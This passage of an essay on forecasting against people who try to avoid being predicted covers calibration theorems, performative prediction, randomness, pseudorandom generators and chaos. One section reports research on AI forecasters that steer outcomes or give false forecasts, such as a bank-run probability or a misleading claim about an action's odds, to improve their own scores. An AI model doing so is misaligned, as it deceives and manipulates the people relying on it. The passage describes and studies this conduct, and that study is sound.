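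The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who reasons consistently about probability must expect to be calibrated, though that expectation may be wrong. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, gave a rule for the weather that makes any such forecaster miscalibrated. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2. If x is above 1/2, it rains with probability 1 − x. No value of x equals the probability of rain it produces. On days when the forecast is 30 per cent, for example, it will rain about 80 per cent of the time, and on days when it is 70 per cent, about 30 per cent of the time.

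Under a simpler rule that Dawid gave the same year, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. This applies the avoider's fixed rule every day. It defeats every *deterministic* forecaster, meaning one whose forecast for today is fully determined by the record so far. The weather may be easy to compute, as Legg's hard sequences are for anyone who can run the predictor.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a weather forecaster who randomizes can make the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies as closely as desired in the long run, whatever the weather does. Such a forecaster might announce "70 per cent" with probability 1/3 and "50 per cent" with probability 2/3.

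The method is fairly simple. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe it as making today's error tend to go in the opposite direction to past errors. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain only in multiples of 10 per cent. So far, the days with a forecast of 40 per cent have included three more rainy days than the forecast implied, and the days with a forecast of 50 per cent have included three fewer. The forecaster then tosses a coin to choose between 40 and 50 for today.

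- If it rains, either the excess at 40 grows by 0.6 of a day or the shortfall at 50 shrinks by 0.5. On average the record gets worse by 0.05.
- If it stays dry, either the excess at 40 shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall at 50 grows by 0.5. On average the record again gets worse by 0.05.

The opponent can't do more damage than this without knowing how the coin fell, and a finer scale of forecasts makes the damage smaller. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbours, or else a forecast with no error at all. It can't rain too seldom on days with a forecast of 0, or too often on days with a forecast of 100, so somewhere between them an excess must give way to a shortfall. (If the two errors differ in size, the coin has to be biased.)

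The guarantee holds only if the opponent acts without seeing today's forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that if the opponent sees how the randomization came out, the guarantee disappears and the forecaster is no better off than a deterministic one. So Foster and Vohra's theorem covers an avoider who knows the forecaster's method and whole record, but not one who reads the day's forecast before deciding what to do.

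Foster and Hart relax the standard to cover that avoider. Ordinary calibration treats 49.9 and 50.1 per cent as separate forecasts. Their *continuous calibration* pools nearby forecasts, and a forecaster can guarantee it with one definite figure a day, even if the opponent sees the figure first. Suppose a forecaster facing Dawid's rule alternates between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, and it rains on every 49.9 day and on no 50.1 day. Both forecasts are far off when judged separately, but pooled they amount to a forecast of 50 per cent on days when it rained half the time.

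Gupta and Ramdas change the standard differently, by letting the forecaster name two nearby probabilities and counting only the one closer to the outcome. This also removes the need to randomize, and the error after T days shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary randomized methods. Ignoring constants, the error after 10,000 days is one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

The example of 49.9 and 50.1 also shows how little a calibrated forecaster may know. Anyone who looked at the last digit could have predicted the rain perfectly, yet the forecaster still met the relaxed standard. Foster and Hart (2023) give a simpler case, where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each rainy day and 0 before each dry one. Another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the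 second, and only the first would help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In their earlier paper, Foster and Hart say that the hedging method would be better described as "backcasting", because it repairs the record without predicting tomorrow's weather.

An avoider therefore has no reason to mind a calibrated opponent as such, since calibration alone doesn't win at matching pennies.

### Retraining on one's own effects

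Since 2020, computer scientists have studied self-altering forecasts made by machine-learning models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. When a company starts using a model, people change their behaviour, the model becomes less accurate, and the company retrains it on the new data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining would not change it, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

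This is again a self-consistent forecast, with a whole model in place of one figure, and retraining corresponds to the pollster's repeated corrections. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. Similarly, in the two elections above, the corrections settle when each point of forecast moves the result by half a point, but swing wildly when it moves the result by two. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning method that does about as well, in the long run, as the best single model chosen with hindsight.

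The earlier work assumed that a small change in a forecast never causes an abrupt change in how people react. Institutions often create such abrupt changes on purpose, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the assumption and shows that a forecaster can still efficiently find randomized forecasts that are calibrated against the outcomes they cause. The forecaster only has to publish forecasts and record the outcomes, without knowing beforehand how people react to forecasts.

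In Scriven's electorate, A gets 54 per cent after a forecast of 50 or less and 48 per cent after anything higher. The method here is to publish 50 with probability 1/3 and slightly over 50 with probability 2/3. The average result is a third of 54 plus two thirds of 48, which is 50, so forecast and result agree on average. In any one election, however, the forecast is wrong by four points or by two, and it never favours the right winner. Perdomo's theorem is therefore a reply to Scriven only if being right on average is good enough.

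Perdomo acknowledges this weakness and gives an extreme example. If the published probability of some event is P, its real probability is P + 0.01 when P is at most 0.5, and P − 0.01 when P is higher, so no single forecast can equal the real probability. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a figure very slightly above it passes every test of calibration that treats nearby forecasts alike, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. Announcing 0 instead would lower the event's real probability to 0.01, and the expected squared error would also be 0.01.

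### Choosing the forecast to suit the forecaster

Announcing 0 in Perdomo's example improves accuracy by changing what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the world as it already is. A forecaster whose predictions influence people can reduce its errors either way, and no one can tell from the size of its errors which it used.

Steering is possible even if every forecast has to be self-consistent, because there may be several to choose from. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the real probability becomes

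p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

The second term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts make themselves true.

| Published probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The bank's customers would presumably much prefer the AI to publish 10 per cent. But training a system to minimize squared error doesn't favour 10 over 90, since both earn the same score. The system scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast isn't self-consistent, because the real probability is then only 94.6 per cent, but it frightens enough people to make the outcome easier to predict.

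Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast has no influence generally stop doing so when it has some. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If the forecast's influence is limited and there are only two possible outcomes, one can design a score whose best forecasts are as close to self-consistent as one likes, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even where such a score exists, it wouldn't determine which of the three self-consistent forecasts the newspaper's AI should publish.

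How far a predictor can steer people with a published forecast depends on how they respond to it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast they believe can bring about whatever it describes. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, because a road that everyone expects to be empty fills up. If a person has two options and always takes the one that wasn't forecast, no forecast the predictor shows them can come true. The predictor can steer that person only with a false forecast, which works like the dummy guard.

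A forecast that influences people can be useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor's system that predicts a disease in time to prevent it, so the forecast is meant to end up false. The worry is that a forecaster will influence people to improve its own score. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes someone who asks an AI what would follow from each of two actions. The first gives a 50 per cent chance of the result the person wants, and the second gives 25 per cent. If the AI is honest, the person takes the first action, and the AI has to forecast a result as uncertain as a coin toss. If it claims that the first action has only a 20 per cent chance, the person takes the second, which is easier to forecast, and the AI scores better. The false claim is never checked, because the score covers only the action taken.

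Hudson's remedy is to ask two AI systems for forecasts and reward each only for being more accurate than the other. Neither system then gains by making the world more predictable, because that helps its rival just as much. Hudson proved that the person takes the better action in every equilibrium, and in a toy environment this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. The basic proof assumes that both systems know the true probabilities. It is less clear whether the scheme would work if the systems knew different things or had learned to cooperate.

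Competition for an audience may limit steering too. Morgenstern thought a monopoly forecast would affect events more than one of several competing forecasts. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, competition between just two firms with interchangeable services reduces each firm's power to steer its users to zero. But few forecasters have a perfect substitute, and a traffic service with millions of users can still fill an empty road by recommending it.

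## What randomizing gives the weaker side

A published forecast can influence people who react to it, but not someone who decides by tossing a coin. As in the game of matching pennies, a person who chooses at random among n equally likely options limits any predictor to a success rate of 1/n, even one with unlimited computing power. The predictor may have a perfect model of the person and know that they plan to choose at random, but it has to name one option before the draw.

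The avoider needs *hidden random bits*, which are 0s and 1s from a chance process whose results the predictor can't observe or calculate before the choice. Three fair coin tosses pick evenly among eight options. For five options, the avoider can number the eight results from 1 to 8 and repeat all three tosses whenever 6, 7 or 8 comes up. The avoider can publish this method, because only the results have to stay secret.

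Lewis and Richardson mention randomizing only in a note. They say it can make an avoider "as unpredictable as anything else, but no more". A person who obeys a coin is exactly as hard to predict as the coin, so a predictor that can foresee the toss can foresee what the person will do. Lewis and Richardson therefore don't think randomizing supports Scriven's theorem, which was meant to hold even if nothing in physics happened by chance.

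### The price of a random choice

The predictor still knows the odds. If 900 avoiders each choose among three restaurants with equal probability, nobody can say where any one of them will eat, but each restaurant will usually get between 270 and 330 of them. That is all a restaurant owner needs to know to decide how much food to buy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson refuses to call this sort of unpredictability freedom. He groups it with the unpredictability of a radioactive atom, which is "merely probabilistic" and fully compatible with being a mechanism.

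The avoider also has to accept options they like less. For example, a diner might value three restaurants at 3, 5 and 7, and value surprising the predictor at 5. Always going to the favourite gives 7 once the predictor has noticed. Picking evenly among all three gives an average meal worth 5 and a surprise two times in three, for a total of about 8.3. Tossing a coin between the best two gives an average meal worth 6 and a surprise half the time, for a total of 8.5. The diner does slightly better this way, even though the predictor is right half the time instead of a third. Including the worst restaurant would be better only if a surprise were worth more than 6.

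Scriven expected an avoider to settle on a mixture "slightly biased" towards the better options, as a poker player does when deciding how often to bluff. But the bias can be large, because the diner meets his definition of an avoider and still does best to drop one option completely.

Anyone who draws at random will also be tempted to ignore a bad draw. If the diner picks evenly among the three restaurants but redraws once if the worst comes up, the chance of each of the other two rises from 3/9 to 4/9. A predictor that accounts for this habit is right 44 per cent of the time instead of 33.

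### Two cities, then five

In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union is the avoider and the American defenders have to guess which city it will attack. The table also includes the case where the Soviet Union knows their guess.

| Where the missiles are | Cities the attackers may choose | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All in one city, and the attackers know which | 2 | 0% |
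| All in one city, picked at random | 2 | 37.5% |
| Divided between both cities | 2 | 5% (Scriven prints 2.5%) |
| All in one city, picked at random | 5 | 15% |

Scriven says that a divided defence fails 95 per cent of the time, then calculates its chance of success as 50 per cent of 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent. But the 50 per cent is the chance of guessing the right city, and defenders with missiles in both cities don't need to guess, so their chance should be 5 per cent. The error doesn't affect his conclusion here, because concentrating the missiles gives a much higher chance, 37.5 per cent. It would matter if a divided defence stopped half of all attacks. The defenders should then divide their missiles, but Scriven's method would halve the 50 per cent to 25 and lead them to concentrate instead.

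Scriven says that the attackers' gain from adding three smaller cities considerably outweighs the loss in value if they value cities by population. That depends on how much smaller the cities are, because extra options help an avoider only if they are good enough to use. Say the first two cities are worth 10 each to the attackers, who can expect 6.25 from a random attack on one of them. If each new city is worth 7, the defenders have to guard the new cities some of the time, because the attackers could otherwise get 7 by attacking one. This weakens the defence of the first two. If each new city is worth only 5, the defenders can ignore the new cities, because attacking even an undefended one would get the attackers less than the 6.25 they could already expect.

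Scriven advises an avoider to enlarge the list of options where possible, hide or misrepresent it, and then draw from it at random, weighting the options if they differ in value. Hiding the list can be as useful as enlarging it, since a predictor can't name a city if it doesn't know the attackers are considering it.

### Dice and quantum coins

A die's position, speed and spin as it leaves the hand largely determine how it will land, so a predictor that could measure them and calculate quickly enough could predict the number before the die stopped. Scriven grants that dice are predictable in principle but thinks this is of no interest to a working scientist. It matters more when the predictor is a machine far more capable than any scientist. But even that machine would need measurements of the throw. If the avoider throws the die behind a screen after the predictor has committed to a prediction,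 the predictor can't measure the throw in time. It would have to forecast how the avoider's hand was going to move.

For greater safety, Scriven recommends a quantum randomizer. In a simple version, a single particle of light meets a mirror that lets half the light through, and the avoider picks 0 if a detector finds the particle on one side and 1 if on the other. Quantum theory gives each result a probability of 1/2 and provides no way to make a better prediction.

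A better theory than quantum theory might let a predictor beat the coin. *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012) illustrates this with a hypothetical property of each particle, Z, that quantum theory leaves out. Suppose that Z is 0 for half the particles and 1 for the rest, and that the avoider's coin gives heads three times in four when Z is 0 and once in four when Z is 1. The coin looks fair to anyone who can't see Z, but a predictor who can see it wins 75 per cent of the time.

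Experiments called Bell tests, after the physicist John Bell, rule out the simplest kind of hidden property. They can be described as a game for two players in separate rooms. Each player gets a random question, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question. They win if their answers agree, unless both questions are 1, when their answers must differ. Players who prepare their answers in advance can satisfy at most three of the four combinations of questions, so they win no more than 75 per cent of the time. According to quantum theory, players who take their answers from measurements on a suitable pair of linked particles can win about 85 per cent of the time, and experimenters have repeatedly exceeded 75 per cent. So the particles can't simply be carrying prepared answers that a predictor might read. The results could still follow from hidden facts if some influence passes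 between the particles faster than light, or if the questions are not independent of the particles.

Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2010) that if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no extension of quantum theory can predict the results better than quantum theory does. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, replied that this argument misuses the assumption of free choice and would imply that Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions that determine what experimenters observe, is incompatible with free will. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, finds a different gap in the proof and concludes that quantum theory is sure to give the best possible predictions only when a result is completely certain or completely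 uncertain.

A fair quantum coin is a case of complete uncertainty, so even on Lin's narrower conclusion, no better theory could make its result predictable. That conclusion doesn't guarantee the same for a quantum coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. An avoider who wants uneven odds should therefore build them from fair tosses, for example by tossing twice and taking the less attractive option only after two tails.

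A reader of *The Unexpected Clanging*, the puzzle about Omega and the monkey, gave two more reasons why no amount of computing would help the predictor. The first is that no device can copy an unknown quantum state (the *no-cloning theorem*), so Omega can't completely scan a person and their equipment and run an exact duplicate ahead of time. Even a duplicate wouldn't help Omega predict the coin, because two particles in the same state can turn up on different sides of the mirror. The second is that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about a foot in a billionth of a second. If Omega is 30 feet away and the avoider takes the bit less than 30 billionths of a second before Omega's deadline, the result can't reach Omega in time.

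Omega could still sabotage the equipment, as the same reader pointed out. For example, a dishonest supplier might sell the avoider a box that just reads out a list of bits made at the factory. If someone made the list with fair coins, the bits would pass every statistical test, but the supplier would know them all. A Bell test can expose this fraud, because two separated boxes that read from lists, like players with prepared answers, can't keep winning more than 75 per cent of the time.

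### How many random bits a long contest needs

An avoider who has fewer random bits than rounds may try to generate the remaining picks from the bits already used. Suppose there are three rounds and only two coin tosses. The avoider uses the tosses for the first two picks, then picks 0 if they were the same and 1 if they were different. The possible sequences are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each pick is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and knowing one pick doesn't help to guess either of the others. But a predictor who knows the rule can work out the third pick from the first two, and so wins two rounds out of three on average.

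Budinich and Fortnow proved that the avoider cannot escape this loss by stretching the bits more cleverly. Against a predictor with unlimited computing power, the avoider loses half a round for every missing bit. With 60 random bits for 100 rounds, the avoider can do no better than toss a coin for 60 rounds and be fully predictable for 40, so the predictor can expect to be right at least 70 times. The predictor does this by majority vote, as with the candidate programs earlier, but the vote is over every possible outcome of the 60 tosses. There are about a billion billion outcomes at the start, and each extra random bit doubles that number.

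*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, by Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, extends the result from matching pennies to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and playing well takes some randomness. It also allows for biased coins, which supply less randomness per toss. A coin that lands heads three times in four supplies only about 0.8 of a bit. In some games where both players can gain from cooperating, the number of bits needed doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds. In one of the paper's examples, each player needs only a single toss, in the last round, because the threat of punishment keeps both cooperating until then. This doesn't help an avoider facing a predictor, because the two have nothing to cooperate about.

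The avoider needs only one random bit per round. Someone who made a two-way choice every minute for eighty years would need about 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes, the size of a photograph. The avoider could generate all the bits beforehand and carry them, but anyone who copied the file would know every choice in advance, so it is safer to draw each bit just before using it.

### Stretching a secret seed

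An avoider who has only a few random bits can run a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that turns a short secret *seed* into a long sequence that looks random to outsiders. The seed determines the whole sequence, so if it is 256 bits long, a predictor who knows the program and has unlimited computing power can take the same kind of vote among seeds and make at most 256 mistakes, even over a million rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the avoider's past picks will normally contain all the information needed to predict the rest, and the predictor's only remaining difficulty is the computing needed to extract it.

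That difficulty comes from *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. In the classic example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a moment, but cryptographers have long believed that an ordinary computer needs far longer to recover the primes from the product.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator that works as follows, using a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output.

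1. The avoider splits the seed into two halves, x and y.
2. They apply f to x, then apply f to the result, and so on, to produce a long chain of numbers.
3. They take one bit from each number in the chain, using y to decide which of its digits to combine.
4. They use these bits as their picks in reverse order, starting from the end of the chain.

The avoider knows x and can calculate forwards to any number in the chain. The predictor sees bits from the end of the chain first, and each new pick comes from one step earlier. Even if the predictor had y and one complete number from the chain, it would have to run f backwards to work out the next pick.

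A modest computer can therefore resist a far larger one. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tested 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10²⁹ times the age of the universe to test them all, while the avoider's phone could produce a pick in far less than a second. If the machine became a million times faster, an avoider with a good generator could cancel the improvement by adding 20 bits to the seed, because each extra bit doubles the number of seeds to test. The same millionfold advantage would be decisive against someone who tried to recompute the prediction. A large quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of tests, but doubling the length of the seed makes up for that.

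This fits with Hibbard's conclusion in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that a large enough advantage in computing resources defeats pseudorandom choices. But if the generator is sound, the advantage needed grows exponentially with the length of the seed, which the weaker side chooses.

All this assumes that one-way functions exist, and Hubáček, Naor and Ullman call their existence the major open problem of cryptography. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in the 1990s that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Budinich and Fortnow show that if one-way functions exist, a short seed keeps any opponent with a realistic amount of computing time extremely close to a 50 per cent success rate, and that otherwise short seeds fail even against such an opponent. Hubáček and his colleagues explain that the opponent would then win by watching the avoider's picks, reconstructing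 enough about the seed to forecast the next pick, and acting on the forecast. They guarantee only a small profit per round, though, and leave open how much more an efficient opponent could take.

A seed must also be long and hard to guess. If someone seeds a generator with the time of day in milliseconds, there are only about 86 million possible seeds, and an ordinary laptop can try them all. Budinich and Fortnow prove that a very short seed can sometimes be enough, but only for a player who can compute for longer than the opponent, which rules out the weaker side. The generator itself must also be hard to predict, and the designers of many generators meant for simulations and games never tried to make them so. With one popular generator, the Mersenne Twister, anyone who sees 624 full outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones.

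### When the assumptions fail

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses had always existed, so people had been relying on a false assumption and learned this only when a stronger party examined it.

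Pseudorandom generators may still be safe. The new standards replace *public-key* systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, so the weaknesses are probably in systems of that kind. An avoider doesn't need to communicate with anyone and can build a generator from an ordinary cipher or hash function. These may be safer because, as Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, public-key systems such as RSA have a lot of mathematical structure that a new discovery might exploit, while ciphers such as AES and hash functions such as SHA-256 are mostly "muddle".

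Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, makes the same case in more detail. A modern hash function is designed to mix a long series of simple operations so that no neat description of the whole remains, and cryptographers have already spent thousands of hours looking for patterns in such designs. He also predicted that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. The December announcement makes that broader prediction look much less reliable, although it reports weaknesses rather than an outright break of any scheme.

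Even if every public-key system failed, generators could survive. Willison (2026) quotes a cryptographer who names two bad outcomes for the field, that AI undermines all the hard problems or that "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't. Losing public-key cryptography would harm online shopping, but an avoider could manage without it.

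Better ideas threaten a generator more than faster machines do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. According to Aumasson, the attack cut the estimated work of breaking one version from 2¹²⁸ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is still impractical, but it helps an attacker as much as a computer a million times faster would. The same research improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, but did not break the full cipher. An avoider can add 20 bits to a seed to keep up with faster hardware, but can't know how many to add to guard against undiscovered attacks.

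But the avoider can combine several sources of chance instead of trusting one. For example, they can take one bit from a generator, one from a quantum device and one from a coin tossed behind a screen, and pick 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. If any one of the three bits is fair, hidden and independent of the other two, the pick is fair, even if the predictor knows the other two. Combining bits also helps when none of them is perfect. If a predictor can guess each of two independent bits correctly 60 per cent of the time, it can guess whether their sum is odd or even only 52 per cent of the time.

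## Noise and chaos in people and their surroundings

People can be hard to predict even if they have no wish to defeat a predictor and don't use random bits to make their choices. Small disturbances in the brain or the surroundings can grow until they change what a person does. For example, if a man takes the bus when it rains and walks when it is dry, a machine that knows this habit perfectly still has to forecast the rain to predict how he will travel.

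### The prediction horizon

A system is *chaotic* if small errors about its present state grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Suppose a predictor's measurement is off by δ at the start. After a time t the error has grown to about

δe^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. If the predictor can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until δe^(λt) reaches Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

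t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Some authors instead use the error's doubling time, which is about 0.69 times as long. The times below for brains and weather are doubling times.

Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position doubles every day, and a forecast is useful while it is right to within a kilometre. If the predictor starts with an error of one metre, the error can grow a thousandfold before the forecast stops being useful. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast horizon is about ten days. A starting error of one millimetre extends the horizon to twenty days, and a thousandth of a millimetre extends it to thirty. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about ten days.

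The predictor's speed doesn't appear in the formula. A faster computer can reduce rounding errors and run a more detailed model, but this stops helping once those errors are smaller than the measurement error. If the predictor has measured a position to six digits, calculating with a thousand digits won't supply the seventh. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula, with an added constant, for any finite-precision algorithm. It also sketches an argument, based partly on the halting problem, that no such algorithm can compute its own horizon for every chaotic system. The horizon may still be easy to find for a particular system.

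### Twelve bounces

Imagine an idealized pinball table, flat and without friction, where a ball bounces between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Now compare two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disc at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. A ball rebounds at the angle at which it arrived, so the outgoing paths differ in direction by at least twice that amount. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least

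2L/R × d = 5d

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball might hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it. If someone could aim only to a tenth of a millimetre, which is a million times less precise, the error would exceed the disc's radius after four bounces, just eight bounces sooner.

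*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses pinball as an example of a game in which no intelligence can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Measuring the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom would not extend the prediction much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. An AI could still outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

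### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Forecasters have long put the limit for predicting weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to work in 1966 by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If the doubling time stayed at five days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend forecasts by more than sixteen days. But according to a 2019 estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total.

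The formula overestimates how far ahead the weather can be forecast because it uses a constant growth rate, and in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the error's last doubling before a forecast fails takes five days, the one before it two and a half, the one before that one and a quarter, and so on. However small the starting error, the times add up to less than ten days. If the real atmosphere is like this, even the logarithmic gain from better measurement has a limit.

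Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran it from the recorded weather on a given day, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and traced the errors back through the model to find how to adjust the starting conditions. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starting conditions cut the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average. They adjusted a smaller set over a longer period, and those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

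Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown that such starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time is an open problem. When they put the same conditions into another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on the fourth day. The adjustments may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults as well as for errors in the measured weather. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) examines how to separate the two.

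Long prediction horizons that come from AI weather models may also be unreliable. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), researchers have found that models such as Pangu-Weather do not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Without that growth, a model could be easier to predict than the weather itself.

But a predictor may not need to forecast the whole state of the atmosphere. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit on weather prediction applies to predicting everything at once, and that components whose errors grow slowly stay predictable for longer. Knowing that a month will be unusually hot may be enough to predict that a family will go to the beach, but not which day.

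*New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, October 2026) reports on a model that may predict the weather well past two weeks ahead, a range at which today's most trusted models are rarely accurate. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote that predicting the weather more than ten days ahead was impossible. That claim now looks too strong, which is a good reason to be wary of exact limits on how far ahead brains can be predicted, since scientists understand brains much less well than the atmosphere.

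### Chaos from atoms to traffic

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos at each scale, from molecules to societies. At the smallest scale, heat keeps atoms moving, and quantum effects add uncertainty. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence couldn't track these motions, because if it could, it would be able to sort fast atoms from slow ones and break the second law of thermodynamics. But physicists usually answer that puzzle by saying the sorter has to use energy to erase its records. If so, the second law makes the tracking take energy without ruling it out.

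Some living things amplify quantum-scale events. European robins seem to navigate by a magnetic sense that depends on the quantum states of pairs of electrons, and a weak oscillating magnetic field disorients them. A light-sensitive cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, but the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until it has detected nearly ten. AI Impacts knows of no evidence for a similar quantum amplifier inside the human brain.

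Single neurons can be steady, regular or chaotic, depending on conditions. The standard equations for a neuron's electrical activity, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on squid, allow all three. Connecting neurons can make them more or less chaotic. A small change in circumstances can make the retina's response chaotic. If a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, each flash produces the same response. Above that rate the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

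Researchers disagree about the evidence for chaos in the whole human brain. They usually look for it with an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode on the head picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some researchers have found signs of chaos in normal recordings, but others have shown that certain kinds of noise would produce the same signs. During an epileptic seizure the chaos is clear, and it involves few enough variables for researchers to reconstruct the pattern.

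The next table shows the doubling times that AI Impacts reports for two of these cases, alongside the one from Charney's weather model. The last column applies the horizon formula to a millionfold improvement in measurement, or about twenty doublings.

| System | Time for an error to double | Extra horizon from measuring a million times better |
|---|---|---|
| Connected neurons in a guinea pig's brainstem | 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
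| Brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| Weather, in the 1966 model | 5 days | 100 days, if small errors grew no faster than large ones |

Chaos can also be slow. The churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so it hardly limits predictions that matter to people alive today.

At the largest scale, the flow of traffic can vary chaotically, which makes it hard to predict when even a punctual commuter will arrive. Financial markets may be chaotic too, but AI Impacts doubts that chaos is the best way to understand them. Traders profit from any patterns they find, and their trading makes those patterns disappear.

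AI Impacts concludes that nobody can completely predict a human brain. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy would match the original for no more than about a second. This limit applies to the detailed activity of neurons, and it does not imply that the copy and the original would soon make different everyday choices, such as what to order for lunch.

### One extra spike

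Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of a rat's brain that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that the fluctuations are pure noise.

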